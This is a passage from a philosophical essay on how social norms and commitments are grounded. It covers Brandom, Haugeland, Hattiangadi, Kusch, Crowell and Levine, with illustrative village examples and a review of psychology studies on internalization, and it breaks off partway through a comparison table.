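We still need to explain what it means that the man may not attend the festival. Perhaps the others will beat him if he tries to enter. The internal sanction then rests on an external one, and the earlier objections apply to the people guarding the gate. Or perhaps someone who attends without the right loses a further right, such as a share of the harvest, and anyone who takes a share anyway loses something else. Brandom allowed for a system in which every sanction is internal and no status ultimately depends on beatings. He described this as norms "all the way down".

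Haugeland's creatures could also keep someone away from a festival. They would need a disposition with a longer condition, such as to bite a neighbor if he went into the hut without a leaf and then comes to the festival. Their behavior might look just like that of Brandom's community, but Brandom would describe the bites as a response to a man who isn't entitled to be there, and Haugeland as a response to a man with a certain history. It is fair to ask what the normative description adds.

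### Does Brandom pass his own test?

Hattiangadi argues that it adds nothing that would help with gerrymandering. On her reading, Brandom explains normative status by people's attributing it to one another, these attributions by practical attitudes, and the attitudes by dispositions to sanction. His explanation starts with normative terms but ends with only dispositions, which he had already argued are not enough.

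Her example has two members of a community that doesn't yet have concepts. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some later circumstances. On Brandom's theory of meaning, calling a thing red commits the speaker to other claims about it, for instance that it is colored and that it isn't blue. When Emma later punishes John, she could be holding him to "that's not blue" or to "that's not grue". "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Her punishment fits both commitments, and she can't pick one out in thought, because the theory is supposed to explain how thoughts with content arise in the first place. If she did have a rule in mind, she would have to understand it correctly, which would bring back the regress.

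Hattiangadi considers several replies on Brandom's behalf. Emma might perceive what John is committed to. But then commitments would exist before anyone had instituted them, whereas Brandom held that we make them. Alternatively, the commitment might be definite because we, who interpret the community, describe it in normative terms, much as an anthropologist uses her own standards to make sense of a foreign people. But John and Emma are imaginary, and Brandom introduced such creatures to show how norms could exist before anyone could talk about them. If they needed our talk to have norms, he would be explaining norms by talk about norms, which reverses the order he intended.

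Brandom might also decline to explain the most basic norms and start from them instead. She points out that he set out to meet Wittgenstein's demands, which he can't do by leaving these norms unexplained. John McDowell, another Pittsburgh philosopher, refuses to explain them too, but he argues against the assumptions behind the regress.

Hattiangadi rejects a comparison with money, which may seem to show that treating something as having a status can be enough to give it that status. A piece of paper is worth ten dollars because people take it to be, but Hattiangadi argues that people who use money already have thoughts about what it is worth. Emma's attitude toward John has no content yet, so it isn't clear what she takes him to have done.

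Hattiangadi calls the result a "sophisticated dispositionalism" that is inadequate by Brandom's own standards. But she finds it plausible that norms are implicit in practice and that creatures at first have only dispositions to respond differently to different things, so she thinks philosophers should reconsider whether a theory based on dispositions can meet Wittgenstein's demands. This conclusion suits Haugeland better than Brandom, because Haugeland relied on dispositions openly.

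Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, defends Brandom by arguing that Hattiangadi mistakes his sanctions for reinforcement, which is how external sanctions work. If the basic sanctions are internal, then what Emma does to John changes his status, and even a blow with a stick can count as a move in a game they are both playing. Salis relies largely on Heath's *Brandom on the sources of normativity* for support, though that paper calls Brandom's first chapter one of the most unsatisfactory in the book.

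On this interpretation, John and Emma each take into account what the other expects and judge each other's actions by those expectations. Salis argues that the question of what John has done wrong therefore arises only for outsiders, because participants in the practice already know the answer. But outsiders have given up the only point of view from which the question can be answered. Hart's observer at the traffic light is in a similar position, because he can't learn what red means to drivers by counting the cars that stop.

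The fact that participants rarely wonder what a penalty was for doesn't answer the objection. Kripke's question applies to participants as well as outsiders, since he asked what made it true that the woman in his example had herself meant plus. Two guards might each feel sure that they understand the norm about the hut, and might have met all of each other's expectations so far, yet discover on the first day of the rains that one of them would let the woman in while the other would beat her.

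Salis accepts that Brandom treats some norms as basic, without explaining them further, and thinks it is misguided to demand an explanation. Someone who explains norms by causes and dispositions has to use ideas such as necessity and possibility, which philosophers haven't managed to reduce to anything simpler either. In his view, it is no worse to start from "entitled" and "forbidden". This is a reasonable defense of using such words, but it means giving up Haugeland's attempt to explain how creatures without norms could come to have them, since Brandom's theory begins with creatures that already have norms.

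It is also unclear whether sanctions could all be internal at the start. Salis mentions Heath's example of a parent who won't pass a dish until the child asks nicely. The child doesn't yet have any rights at the table to lose, so at first she is presumably moved by wanting the food. Brandom's own example of hominids with sticks raises the same doubt. Salis thinks Brandom used the sticks mainly to show that sanctions can't be entirely physical, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1997 reply, where he uses beating as his example of how creatures without language treat an action as incorrect.

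A less ambitious answer is that censure never fixes exactly one norm and doesn't have to. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom (2020)*, a blog post, argues that each addition to the account leaves fewer possible rules. Past behavior at the hut fits countless rules. Fewer of them also fit what people would do in cases that haven't come up, and fewer still fit what people would do to anyone who acted differently. What remains may be definite enough for us to say that the community has a norm, even if some odd cases are undecided.

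The post compares this with judges who decide new cases by precedent. Earlier decisions limit what a judge can do without settling everything, and each new decision makes the law more definite. In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a study of Hegel, Brandom describes the judge as presenting past decisions as the gradual discovery of a rule that already existed. Haugeland's creatures can't describe their past this way, but their norms could become more definite in a similar way. In the first week of the rains, some guards might let in people with wet leaves while others beat them, and no guard would be mistaken, because the norm doesn't cover wet leaves yet. As the guards copy and censure one another, they will probably come to treat wet leaves alike, and after that a guard who treats them differently is likely to be beaten.

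## Could a whole community be mistaken?

Once every guard lets people in with wet oak leaves, nobody can object that the whole community has misunderstood its own norm. This is easy to accept for a norm about entering a hut, but harder for the sailor who called a cloud an iceberg, because he would be just as mistaken if everyone on board agreed with him.

Haugeland later raised this objection himself. In "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his collection *Having Thought* (1998), he wrote that an account of objectivity has "a fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. By objectivity he meant, roughly, that whether people are right about a thing depends on the thing itself and not just on their habits of talking about it. Henry Jackman examines the essay in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* and agrees with him about the flaw. The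 1982 account seems to have it too, since it explained the use of words, like the use of screwdrivers, by what a community imitates and censures.

### Greetings and deer

Haugeland later called greetings, dance steps and the like *instituted* phenomena. They are what they are only because of how a community treats them. Suppose everyone in a village turns left after the third step of a dance. If the villagers all come to turn right, turning right becomes the proper step. A historian could show that they have changed the dance, but not that they are all dancing it wrong.

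The members of a community can all be mistaken on a particular occasion, for example if the hall is dark and everyone thinks a man turned left when he turned right. They can also misdescribe what they do, insisting that one greets people at ten paces when they only ever object at eight. Haugeland claimed that they can't all be *systematically* wrong about the proper step or greeting, because it is whatever they systematically treat as proper.

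A whole community can, however, be mistaken about an animal. Jackman's example is a cow that someone sees far off and takes for a deer. Suppose everyone in a certain valley makes this mistake about cows on the far hillside at dusk. Parents point out the "deer", children copy them, and people laugh at anyone who says "cow". Imitation and censure work here just as they do for a greeting, so a villager who says "deer" is speaking properly by the valley's standards, even though the animal is a cow. Haugeland thought objectivity requires that it be possible for people to do everything their community approves of and still get the object wrong.

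Philosophers already had trouble explaining this kind of mistake in a single person. If a man says "deer" both when he sees deer and when he sees distant cows, perhaps his word simply means "deer or distant cow", and he is right every time. This is called the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". One response is to count the man as wrong when he uses the word differently from his neighbors. That helps only if the neighbors do better than he does. If everyone in the valley responds as he does, the problem returns, because "deer" might mean "deer or distant cow" for all of them.

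### How findings can refute one another

Haugeland's replacement for the communal standard relies on two kinds of skill. *Mundane skills* are ordinary abilities to recognize things and deal with them. A chess player uses them to tell a rook from a bishop, or a straight line from a diagonal. *Constitutive skills* are abilities to tell whether what one has found meets the standards for things of that sort. The player uses one when she notices that a rook has moved diagonally, which rooks can't do. These standards are *constitutive* because a thing has to meet them to count as an object of the domain.

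The two kinds of skill depend on each other. People can't tell whether a rook has moved legally unless they can recognize rooks, and nothing would count as a rook without standards for what a rook does.

A constitutive standard also has to rule out something that people could recognize if it happened. Chess players, for example, could recognize a rook moving diagonally, though the rules forbid it. Haugeland called whatever people could recognize *conceivable*, and whatever also meets the standards *possible*. The *excluded zone* contains what is conceivable but not possible. If this zone were empty, no observation could count as a sign of trouble.

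Suppose a woman in the valley walks toward the animal on the hillside. At four hundred paces she takes it for a deer. At a hundred paces its head looks like a cow's, at twenty she hears it moo, and when she reaches it she finds she can milk it. She has one finding of "deer" and three of "cow".

These findings conflict only because deer do not turn into cows. If they did, the animal could have been a deer at six o'clock and a cow at ten past, and all four findings would be correct. Noticing the conflict takes a constitutive skill, so for Haugeland a test involves at least two exercises of mundane skill and one of constitutive skill.

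The standard doesn't determine which finding is wrong. But if the woman keeps the first one, she has to reject the other three, which she made by sight, hearing and touch. If she rejects the first, she can keep the others, and the distance and poor light explain her error. In Haugeland's metaphor, the other findings "gang up on" the isolated one.

When Haugeland spoke of an overwhelming majority of results, he must have meant a majority among all the findings that bear on one another, however many people share a mistaken one. Suppose two hundred villagers look across the valley and say "deer", while one woman walks over and finds otherwise. The findings of "deer" outnumber hers, but they all come from the same skill used in the same poor conditions. They also conflict with many other things the villagers find, such as the eleven cows the farmer counts into the barn every night and the absence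 of deer tracks on the hillside.

Even if nobody ever walked over, the villagers would presumably still be wrong, because they have skills that would expose the mistake if they did. Haugeland therefore still needs facts about what people would do, as he did in 1982, but these now include the fact that they would discover they had all been mistaken.

Such testing fails if people will accept any result. The woman could conclude that some deer turn into cows as one gets closer, which would make all four findings compatible and leave the first untested. Haugeland wrote that if people revised their skills at the first sign of trouble, "all 'testing' is a farce". People have to treat an apparent impossibility as a problem, look again, and try to find out what went wrong. In Kraatz's example, someone who understands an object as a ball expects it to roll when pushed and not to vanish and reappear.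 A responsible investigator who seemed to see it vanish would insist on an explanation. Haugeland traced this insistence to an existential commitment, which is a person's own resolve to hold to the standards and not a status that others confer.

This helps to explain why he left the social-practice view. Joseph Rouse (2015), in *Articulating the World*, groups the later Haugeland with Brandom, McDowell and Donald Davidson, who all asked how people's claims could be about objects at all before asking which claims are true. On Rouse's account, Haugeland concluded that objects can govern what people say and do only if people are committed to preserving an excluded zone. Rouse sees a general difficulty for theories of social practice, because if performances respond only to one another, it isn't clear how they could answer to anything except the continuation of the practice. The children who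 copy "deer" and the neighbors who laugh at "cow" could keep their habit going even if the hillside were empty.

### Can the standards themselves be false?

Jackman considers the two kinds of skill an advance on theories that use recognition alone. But he objects that Haugeland allows findings to correct one another and never allows them to show that a constitutive standard is false. Haugeland wrote that to modify the constitutive skills "is to change the game itself". This is reasonable for chess, where players who start letting the king move two squares have taken up a different game rather than corrected a mistake about kings. People who study animals, however, are trying to find out what the rules are. They may have had the rules wrong, and they are still studying the same animals after they correct the mistake.

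Jackman borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that being an animal is one of the standards for cats, and that scientists discover that everything people have ever called a cat was a robot. Jackman argues that, on Haugeland's view, there would never have been any cats. It seems more natural to say that cats exist and that everyone was wrong about them. This would be an error shared by the whole community, which is what Haugeland set out to allow for.

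The objection also applies to the history of science. Haugeland endorsed Thomas Kuhn's remark that scientists with competing paradigms work in different worlds, and explained it by saying that their standards constitute different objects. But Aristotle's physics eventually broke down. If its standards constituted its objects, then for two thousand years its followers were talking about things that didn't exist, rather than being wrong about falling stones. Jackman concludes that Haugeland's standards can prove unworkable but never mistaken.

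Haugeland said that constitutive skills are open to repair, and that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, people may have to repair both kinds of skill. But his best reply is probably to keep the list of constitutive standards short. "Cats are animals" need not be on it. A more plausible standard is that things don't change their nature capriciously or exist for some observers and not for others. Haugeland wrote that we would reject as unreal any "things" that behaved this way. If cats turned out to be robots, they would still meet this standard, and "cats are animals" would be an ordinary false belief. The standard that deer don't turn into cows would follow from the more general one.

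This reply answers the example of the cats but not another of Jackman's examples. Einstein might have thought that no physical object could act on another at a distance. A later physicist could believe he had discovered a case of this and still call what he had found physical. The standard here is very general, yet we would naturally say that Einstein was wrong about physical objects, not that they had ceased to exist.

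Jackman recommends *holism*, on which people may have to give up any belief, including a standard, if enough of their other beliefs count against it. Haugeland could accept this without much damage to his account of the cow. People could then give up the standard that deer don't turn into cows without changing the subject, but only after a long struggle. They would still have to resist giving it up too soon, or the farce would return. Either way, everyone in the valley can be wrong about the deer, so Jackman's objection doesn't support the communal standard that Haugeland abandoned.

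### Kusch's defense of the community

Other philosophers think that Haugeland should have continued to base norms on the community. Martin Kusch, who also criticizes Haugeland's account of objectivity, defends a communal theory in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002). Kusch holds that norms can exist only in communities, and that a person can follow a rule only while taking part in a group whose other members follow the same rule. He argues that someone follows a rule only if there is a difference between what seems right to her and what is right, and that there is no such difference for a person entirely on her own.

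John McDowell objected that a community is no better off than a lone person. Whatever the community approves will seem right to it, so if a lone person has no use for the word "right", neither does a community. Kusch answers with Donna Summerfield's argument that this objection works only if we imagine the community as one enormous individual to whom things seem a certain way. A community is many people, and each of them can think she is right when the others reject what she has done. The difference between seeming right and being right therefore exists for every member, even if it doesn't exist for the community as a whole.

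Brandom had raised the same enormous individual as an objection to communal theories, and Summerfield uses it to defend them. The defense works well for greetings, where we don't need to suppose that everyone could be wrong at once, but it doesn't help with "deer." Any villager who says "deer" could find that her neighbors disagree, but in this valley they all call a cow a deer, so each answer passes the test that the others provide. It doesn't follow from each person's being able to be wrong by the standards of the rest that all of them can be wrong together.

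Another of Kusch's arguments threatens Haugeland's alternative more directly. Kusch and his wife make it a rule to go running in the morning. When they adopt it, they haven't thought about visiting relatives, illness or hangovers, and they determine what the rule requires as they decide what to do about each. If he followed the rule alone, he could decide every case as he pleased, and whatever he decided would be right. By the same reasoning, if the woman on the hillside were alone, it would be up to her whether "deer don't turn into cows" has an exception for dusk. Only other people's refusal to accept the exception could make it a mistake.

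Kusch considers an apparent counterexample. A man working alone on a Rubik's cube thinks he has solved it because the three sides he can see are each a single color. When he turns the cube around, he finds that he hasn't. His solution seemed right to him but was wrong, and nobody else was involved. Kusch replies that the man still has to decide what counts as a solution. He might aim for a pattern of several colors, limit himself to a hundred moves, or allow himself to look things up.

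These questions are about which puzzle the man is solving. Once he has decided that each side must be one color, it isn't up to him whether there is a red square on the blue side. If he later decides that a single red square is acceptable, he has abandoned the puzzle he set himself rather than solved it. This seems to be the best reply on behalf of Haugeland, who also distinguished meeting a standard from giving up the game.

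Kusch could answer that if the man is alone, nobody else can say which of the two he has done. If he forgives himself every red square, it makes little sense to say that he has a standard. Haugeland would agree, because he thought standards require people who refuse to tolerate such mistakes. He and Kusch disagree about whether a person can hold herself to a standard or others must hold her to it.

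Kusch and Haugeland agree on more than this suggests. Kusch discusses a boy who grew up alone on an island and keeps dried fruit in red pots. One day his color vision changes and he can't find any red pots. Kusch denies that the boy's disappointment gives him an idea of error. Haugeland could agree, since a disappointment is just another finding until someone insists that pots don't disappear from a shelf by themselves. Haugeland could also grant that people learn to insist on such things from their parents and neighbors. A child can learn from her mother that deer don't turn into cows, and later use this to show that her mother has been pointing at cows.

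### What remains of the 1982 account

According to Kraatz, Haugeland continued to think that das Man does much to determine what a person is, but he came to believe that it describes only an unowned way of living. "Ownedness" was his word for what English translations of Heidegger usually call authenticity, in which a person takes responsibility for her own life as a whole. He thought that a person needs social norms before she can do this, but that she also leaves them behind in a certain respect, so social norms can't explain it. This gave him a reason to change his mind about Heidegger that doesn't depend on the argument about deer.

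Conformism may still be right about etiquette. If a community stops treating a bow as polite, nothing else about the bow could show that the community is mistaken. The same is largely true of dress, forms of address, and who goes through a door first. Conformism may also partly explain other practices. In chess with unwritten rules, only the players' censure makes a piece a bishop, but everyone at a match may still overlook that the bishop is attacking the king.

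Custom likewise explains only part of language. English speakers use the sound "deer" for deer by custom, and the villagers no doubt learned both the word and some of their skill at spotting the animals through copying and correction. But custom doesn't make a cow on the hillside a deer. The slogan that all intentionality is instituted referral is therefore too strong, since institution can help explain how a word comes to have a use but doesn't explain what makes a particular statement true.

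### The lone moral critic

It is less clear where morality belongs. Suppose that whenever twins are born in a village, the family leaves the second child in the forest to die. Everyone approves, including the mothers, and the neighbors shun any family that keeps both. Slavery would be a poor example of such unanimity because the slaves presumably objected, but newborns can't. Then one woman hides the second of her twin daughters and tells her neighbors that what they do is wrong.

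If the community's censure is the only standard, the woman who hid the child acted improperly, and her neighbors are no more mistaken than the villagers who turn left in their dance. If she persuaded them, hiding the child would become proper, but she would not have been right before that. Every moral reformer would be wrong until she had persuaded her community. Most people find this hard to believe, and it is the main reason to doubt that conformism could be a complete account of morality.

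Haugeland gave a partial answer in his 1982 paper. According to another review of *Dasein Disclosed*, he thought that self-criticism normally arises when the norms a person lives under conflict. Mothers in the woman's village are supposed to protect their children, so as a mother she can criticize one norm by appealing to another. Her neighbors may find this persuasive because they accept both norms. But Haugeland added that such criticism takes place among a person's existing roles, with "no external or higher standard" for judging them. The village could also remove the conflict by deciding that mothers owe nothing to second twins, and if the norm always included that exception, there was no conflict to begin with.

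Her defenders could also point out that the villagers may abandon the children because they believe a second twin brings drought. If so, they are all wrong about the weather, just as the valley is wrong about deer, and they could find evidence against their belief by keeping twins for a few years and measuring the rainfall. Many cruel practices probably rest partly on false beliefs like this. But some villagers might learn the truth about rain and still abandon twins, because that is what one does with twins. The woman would say they were still wrong, but she could not use facts about the weather to support her claim.

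Rouse suggests a different way to understand a woman who says "We don't abandon our children." A parent who tells a child "We don't hit other children, do we?" isn't reporting that children never hit one another, since she says it because they do. Rouse thinks a practice is held together by an unsettled question about what it demands and why it matters, which people answer differently as they carry it on. The woman could then be making a claim about what the village's care for children has been about all along. This gives her more to say than conformism does, but only by denying that agreement settles what the norm is. Her claim also remains open to dispute, because on Rouse's view there is no already fixed norm that could prove her right.

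A conformist's safest answer is to claim only that the norm about twins has de facto force. The woman can then agree that she has acted improperly in that sense and still say that the practice is wrong in another sense. This is consistent, but conformism then provides no basis for deciding whether she is right.

The later account might handle this case better if moral judgments can conflict in the way findings about cows do. The villagers judge that they must care for the first twin and need not care for the second, and they can find no relevant difference between the two. If cases that are alike in every relevant way must be treated the same, these judgments can't all be correct, and the woman may be the only person who refuses to accept the combination. But the conflict doesn't determine which judgment to give up, since abandoning both twins would also remove it. Further findings settled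 the matter of the cow, but the philosophers Haugeland drew on already disagreed about whether morality has anything comparable. According to the same review, Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, thought experience could confirm or disconfirm even people's most basic values, while Heidegger rejected this as a scientific idea of truth that doesn't suit the fundamental priorities of a life.

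## What separates commitment from conformity?

The woman who hid her second twin defied her whole village, but a man could defy his village out of spite, without being committed to anything. Mothers who follow the norm and protect their first twins may do so wholeheartedly. So we can't tell whether people are committed just from whether they follow a norm. Commitment must depend on how a person holds to a standard, and Haugeland gave two different accounts of this, sixteen years apart.

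### Owning a role

Haugeland's 1982 account uses only what conformism already supplies. A conformist can censure its own failures, and if it has language, it can do so in advance by asking itself what it would do in some situation. If it disapproves of the answer, Haugeland wrote, it can "change its mind" and needn't punish itself.

Self-censure by itself only adds one more censor, but Haugeland thought something new happens when a person's roles make incompatible demands. His example is a man who is a breadwinner, a shop foreman, a political activist and an aspiring artist. Suppose the workers in his shop go on strike. As a foreman he is supposed to keep the machines running, but as an activist he is supposed to join the picket. He can "slide", meeting whichever demand is more pressing at the moment, running the machines while the manager is around and carrying a placard when his comrades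 are. Or he can face the conflict and make up his mind, perhaps by resigning as foreman.

Haugeland called facing the conflict self-criticism. The man changes or gives up some roles in the light of others and then keeps to the result, whereas when he slides, the stronger disposition simply wins. A role that was his just because he happened to play it becomes, if it survives this scrutiny, "mine because I claim it, by my own choice". Haugeland called a life led this way an owned one.

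Haugeland illustrated what is missing from an unowned life with an imaginary chess device that can find a strong move in any position but has no overall sense of trying to win. He denied that its moves add up to a game, and concluded that "it doesn't really play chess". In the same way, a person may know how to play each of his roles without knowing how to lead one life.

But a device that always finds a strong move will win often, and it isn't obvious what trying to win would add. Suppose somebody replaces the position on the board mid-game with one from another match. The device finds a strong move just as readily, because its choice depends only on the current position. A human player would protest that this isn't her game. The foreman who slides is like the device, since what he does at each moment suits his current role but has no connection with what he did an hour earlier.

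On this account, commitment grows out of conformism and continues to depend on it. Haugeland wrote that, small variations aside, the anyone is the only source of "ways of understanding oneself". A person owns a role by embracing some parts of what the community offers and refusing others. Ownership is a matter of degree, since nobody owns all of his roles or none of them, and a community can have roles only if its members play them fairly consistently.

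Because roles are judged only against one another, the man who resigns as foreman does no better or worse than one who gives up politics to keep his job, as long as each sticks to his decision. A gangster who settles a conflict between his trade and his family by leaving his family also owns his role. Haugeland could accept that an owned life need not be a good one. The account's implications for factual matters are harder to accept. Suppose a ship's navigator also practices astrology, and the two methods give different times to sail. Giving up navigation for astrology would make his life more consistent, but his ships might still run aground.

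### A stance that nobody confers

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland used *existential commitment* to explain why people won't accept an apparent impossibility, such as a deer turning into a cow. In passages that Crowell quotes in *Commitment*, Haugeland describes it as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance", which is "no sort of obligation" and not a "communal status". He wrote that its authority "comes from nowhere other than itself".

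A woman appointed by a village council to test the water in its wells has an obligation to do the tests and the status of official tester, which the council can take away. She could have both and still write "clean" whatever she saw. In Haugeland's sense, she is committed if she refuses to accept an impossible result, such as the same jar of water seeming clean at noon and foul at one, and doesn't give up this stance at the first odd result. The council can tell her to look into such results, but it can't make her refuse to accept them.

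Commitment is different from stubbornness. In "Truth and Finitude" (2000), Haugeland argued that a resolute person holds to a way of understanding things but is ready to give it up if it keeps failing. If the tester's jars keep giving contradictory results after every check, she must eventually conclude that her test doesn't measure what she thought. The navigator would likewise have to count the wrecks as evidence against his astrology. This readiness to give up a failing understanding is the main advance on the 1982 account, in which people only had to make their roles consistent with one another.

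Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, uses another of Haugeland's examples to explain this responsiveness to facts. Birds that eat butterflies in a region where most yellow ones are poisonous have inherited a tendency to avoid anything yellow. A starving bird that turns away from a harmless yellow butterfly acts correctly by the inherited pattern but wrongly for its situation, and it can't tell the difference. Huemer argues that to follow a rule, a creature must be able to tell whether a move is proper within the practice and whether it suits the case at hand, and must be able to break the rule on purpose when the two conflict.

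Huemer gives the community a larger role than the later Haugeland did. He thinks that following a rule takes both resilience and an inclination to keep adjusting one's behavior to other people's, as speakers do when their language changes. He therefore describes rule-following from the point of view of "we" rather than "I". However, resilience and adjustment can conflict. A speaker who alone keeps using a word in its old sense will soon be misunderstood, but a tester who adjusts her results to suit her neighbors may poison them. Which one a person should favor seems to depend on whether the standard concerns anything besides what the community does.

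### Can people bind themselves?

If the tester's commitment gets its authority only from her, it isn't clear how it can bind her. Suppose she resolves in autumn to visit every well each week. In February, with snow on the path, she resolves to leave out the well on the hill. She may have broken her commitment, or she may have replaced it with a new one. If she had promised a neighbor, only the neighbor could have released her. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person bound only to himself isn't bound, because whoever can bind can also release.

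In 2002, Rouse objected to Haugeland that a self-determined commitment "could have only the semblance of authority". He borrowed Kierkegaard's comparison of such authority to that of a king in a country where revolution is legitimate.

Crowell asks what else could bind a person. Chains hold a prisoner only until he breaks them. Custom shapes people before they can think about it, but it doesn't bind a nonconformist who doesn't mind disapproving looks. Law adds punishment, but a revolutionary who doesn't fear punishment is bound only if the law is legitimate, and that legitimacy also needs explaining.

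A role binds a person only as long as she cares about it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who calls such roles practical identities, agrees that people can stop caring about any particular one. But she argues that everyone must value being human, because a human being is an animal that needs reasons to act. Crowell replies that even if people need reasons, it doesn't follow that they ought to value anything.

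His own answer starts from what Heidegger called anxiety. Crowell's *Heidegger, Care, and Reason* (2013) describes this as a condition in which a person still recognizes the demands of her roles, but none of them motivates her. A teacher might know she has essays to mark and feel nothing about it. Without a role, she can neither act nor deliberate, which raises the question of how any reason could be *her* reason.

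In *Commitment*, Crowell argues that one responsibility remains even so. The teacher didn't choose her upbringing or her students' expectations, but she can't avoid treating such facts as possible reasons, which she may accept or reject. Because she lives among other people, she also has to answer to them for the reasons she accepts. She never imposed this responsibility on herself, so she can't repeal it. Crowell concludes that Rouse's comparison with the king doesn't apply, because legitimacy matters only where someone has made a law.

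In the case of the wells, this gives the tester some protection against her own whims. Crowell agrees that people can abandon any particular commitment, so the tester may leave out the well on the hill, but she owes an explanation to the people who drink from it. "The path is icy and nobody uses that well in winter" would be an explanation, while "I changed my mind" hardly would. Yet having to explain herself only limits how she may give up the commitment, and doesn't account for what holds her to it in the meantime. Whether her explanation is good enough also depends on the ice and the drinkers, not just on her resolve.

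Crowell's objection to Korsgaard may also apply to his own answer. If people can't avoid treating their circumstances as possible reasons, it is odd to call doing so an obligation, since nobody can breach it. Crowell says that people can still do it authentically or inauthentically, that is, with or without acknowledging their responsibility. They can certainly fail to acknowledge it, but he then has to explain why they ought to, and the fact that everyone treats circumstances as possible reasons doesn't explain that.

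A more modest reply is that a person can give up a standard at will but can't choose what meets it. The tester can stop testing whenever she likes, but as long as she is trying to find out whether the water is clean, she can't make it clean by deciding that it is. This explains how a commitment she took up herself can require her to do things she doesn't want to do. The reply also concedes something to Rouse, because nothing in the commitment itself forbids her to quit.

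Brandom avoids the puzzle by denying that commitment depends on resolve. In *Making It Explicit*, a commitment is a normative status, something that others may hold a person to, and she can acquire one without meaning to. He mentions the eighteenth-century English practice of "taking the queen's shilling", in which a man who accepted a coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he didn't understand what that meant. Such a man can't release himself by changing his mind, but he may be committed in this sense while planning to desert. Brandom's theory therefore explains what people owe one another better than it explains which commitments they will keep when they could get away with breaking them.

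### Choosing among the roles on offer

Other people can hold a doctor to the standards of medicine, but a student can't use those standards to settle whether to become a doctor. Levine (2025), in *Heidegger on Anxiety and Normative Practice*, bases an account of individual choice on this limit of shared standards. She starts from two charges critics have made against Heidegger. The *mere conformism* charge is that people in his account simply do what one does and lack the distance from norms needed to criticize them. The *decisionism* charge is that authentic people escape this only by choosing arbitrarily, for the sake of having decided.

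Levine counts Haugeland and Crowell among the interpreters who answer the first charge. On their reading, anxiety shows a person that the norms of her role have authority over her because she cares about meeting them. She can then take responsibility for those norms and ask, for example, what being a good parent ought to involve. Levine accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out the question of who to be.

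That question looks unanswerable if anxiety makes every way of life seem worthless. If a person finds a reason to return to her old life, she is deferring to received ideas again, and if she finds none, her choice is arbitrary. The philosopher Denis McManus calls this the "Motivation Problem".

Levine responds by describing anxiety differently. She compares it to the "yips", in which an athlete suddenly can't make a familiar movement, sometimes after becoming conscious of making it. Franz Kafka described something similar in his diary. He wrote that he could swim like other people, but he had not forgotten that he once couldn't, and so he could not swim after all.

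One of Levine's examples is a mother who makes furniture for her daughter. In anxiety, she would notice that she has been taking up some possibilities and passing over others all her life, and that she doesn't know what it would be to do this well. Other ways of living don't seem worthless to her. She knows what lawyers and teachers generally do, but she can't see what it would mean for *her* to be one.

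Levine argues that shared norms can't settle this because they give good reasons for far more than anyone can do in one life. The woman has to work out what each possibility would mean as a way of living her own life, while also working out what would count as living it well. Her interpretation gives her a basis for choosing, and she is answerable for it. Levine thinks this answers the charge of decisionism.

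This fills a gap in the 1982 account. Haugeland's foreman could only choose among roles he already had, and a person whose roles never conflicted would have had nothing to resolve. On Levine's account, even such a person can ask whether to go on with those roles. But her answer to the decisionism charge seems incomplete. If the woman doesn't know at the outset what living well would be, she could probably interpret her possibilities in several ways, and Levine offers no test for which is right. Choosing on the basis of an interpretation is less arbitrary than a blind leap, but the interpretation may itself be arbitrary.

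### When people make a standard their own

Psychologists have studied a related difference by watching what people do once the pressure is gone. In 1958 Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes of social influence. In *compliance*, a person goes along to get a reward or avoid a punishment. In *identification*, she adopts an attitude because it is part of her relationship with a person or group she admires. In *internalization*, she accepts it because it fits her own values.

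Kelman tested the distinction in 1954 on Black students at an American college, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should keep an all-Black student body even if the court ruled against segregation. Some students heard that the speaker controlled funds their college needed, others that he was a prominent student leader, and others that he was an expert on the subject. They then answered questions about the issue three times, first on a signed form the speaker would supposedly see, then anonymously right afterwards, and again anonymously one or two weeks later in a different setting.

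When the speaker controlled the funds, students agreed with him more on the signed form than on the anonymous ones. When he was a student leader, agreement stayed about as high on the first anonymous form but fell in the later session. When he was an expert, agreement stayed about the same throughout. Kelman had predicted this pattern because he assumed that people comply with those who have power over them, identify with those they find attractive, and internalize what they hear from those they find credible.

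The experiment shows only that an attitude lasted for a week or two without anyone watching. That isn't enough to equate internalization with commitment, even though imitation resembles identification and censure resembles compliance. A person can also keep to a standard in private because she has learned to punish herself for breaking it. By Kelman's definition, this isn't internalization if she doesn't share the values behind the standard, but an anonymous questionnaire can't always reveal whether she does.

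Later research separates the two more clearly. Richard Ryan and James Connell (1989) asked schoolchildren why they did things such as their homework. Some cited guilt or shame, a kind of motivation psychologists call *introjection*, and others said they thought the work was important. Children who gave either kind of reason tended to try harder. But those who cited guilt or shame also tended to be more anxious and to cope worse with failure, while those who thought the work was important tended to enjoy school more. These are correlations, so they don't show that the reasons caused the differences.

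Toddlers differ in how they follow rules. Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan (1995) distinguished children who embraced their mothers' requests, which they called "committed compliance", from children who cooperated only with continued prompting. Children who showed committed compliance with a ban on touching attractive toys were also more likely to leave the toys alone when nobody else was in the room. This need not be commitment in Haugeland's sense, because a toddler may leave the toys alone without any idea of what the rule is for.

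Some adults also resist changes in the opinion around them. Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka (2012) exposed people who opposed torture to a majority that supported it. The more strongly participants saw their opposition as a moral matter, the less they gave way to the majority. But a moral conviction could itself be a habit of self-censure acquired long ago from a different group.

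### Four test cases

The table uses the example of the tester and her wells to compare what a plain conformist, a conformist who has internalized her community's censure, and a committed agent would probably do in four situations. The second punishes herself as her neighbors would, so her case is closer to introjection than to internalization in Kelman's sense.

| Situation | Conformist | Conformist with internalized censure | Committed agent |
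|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | Tests the well on the hill out of habit, but drifts into skipping it | Tests it, and feels guilty if she doesn't | Tests it |
| The community stops caring about the tests | Soon stops testing | Continues out of guilt, but gradually adopts the new attitude | Continues unless she finds a reason that concerns the water |
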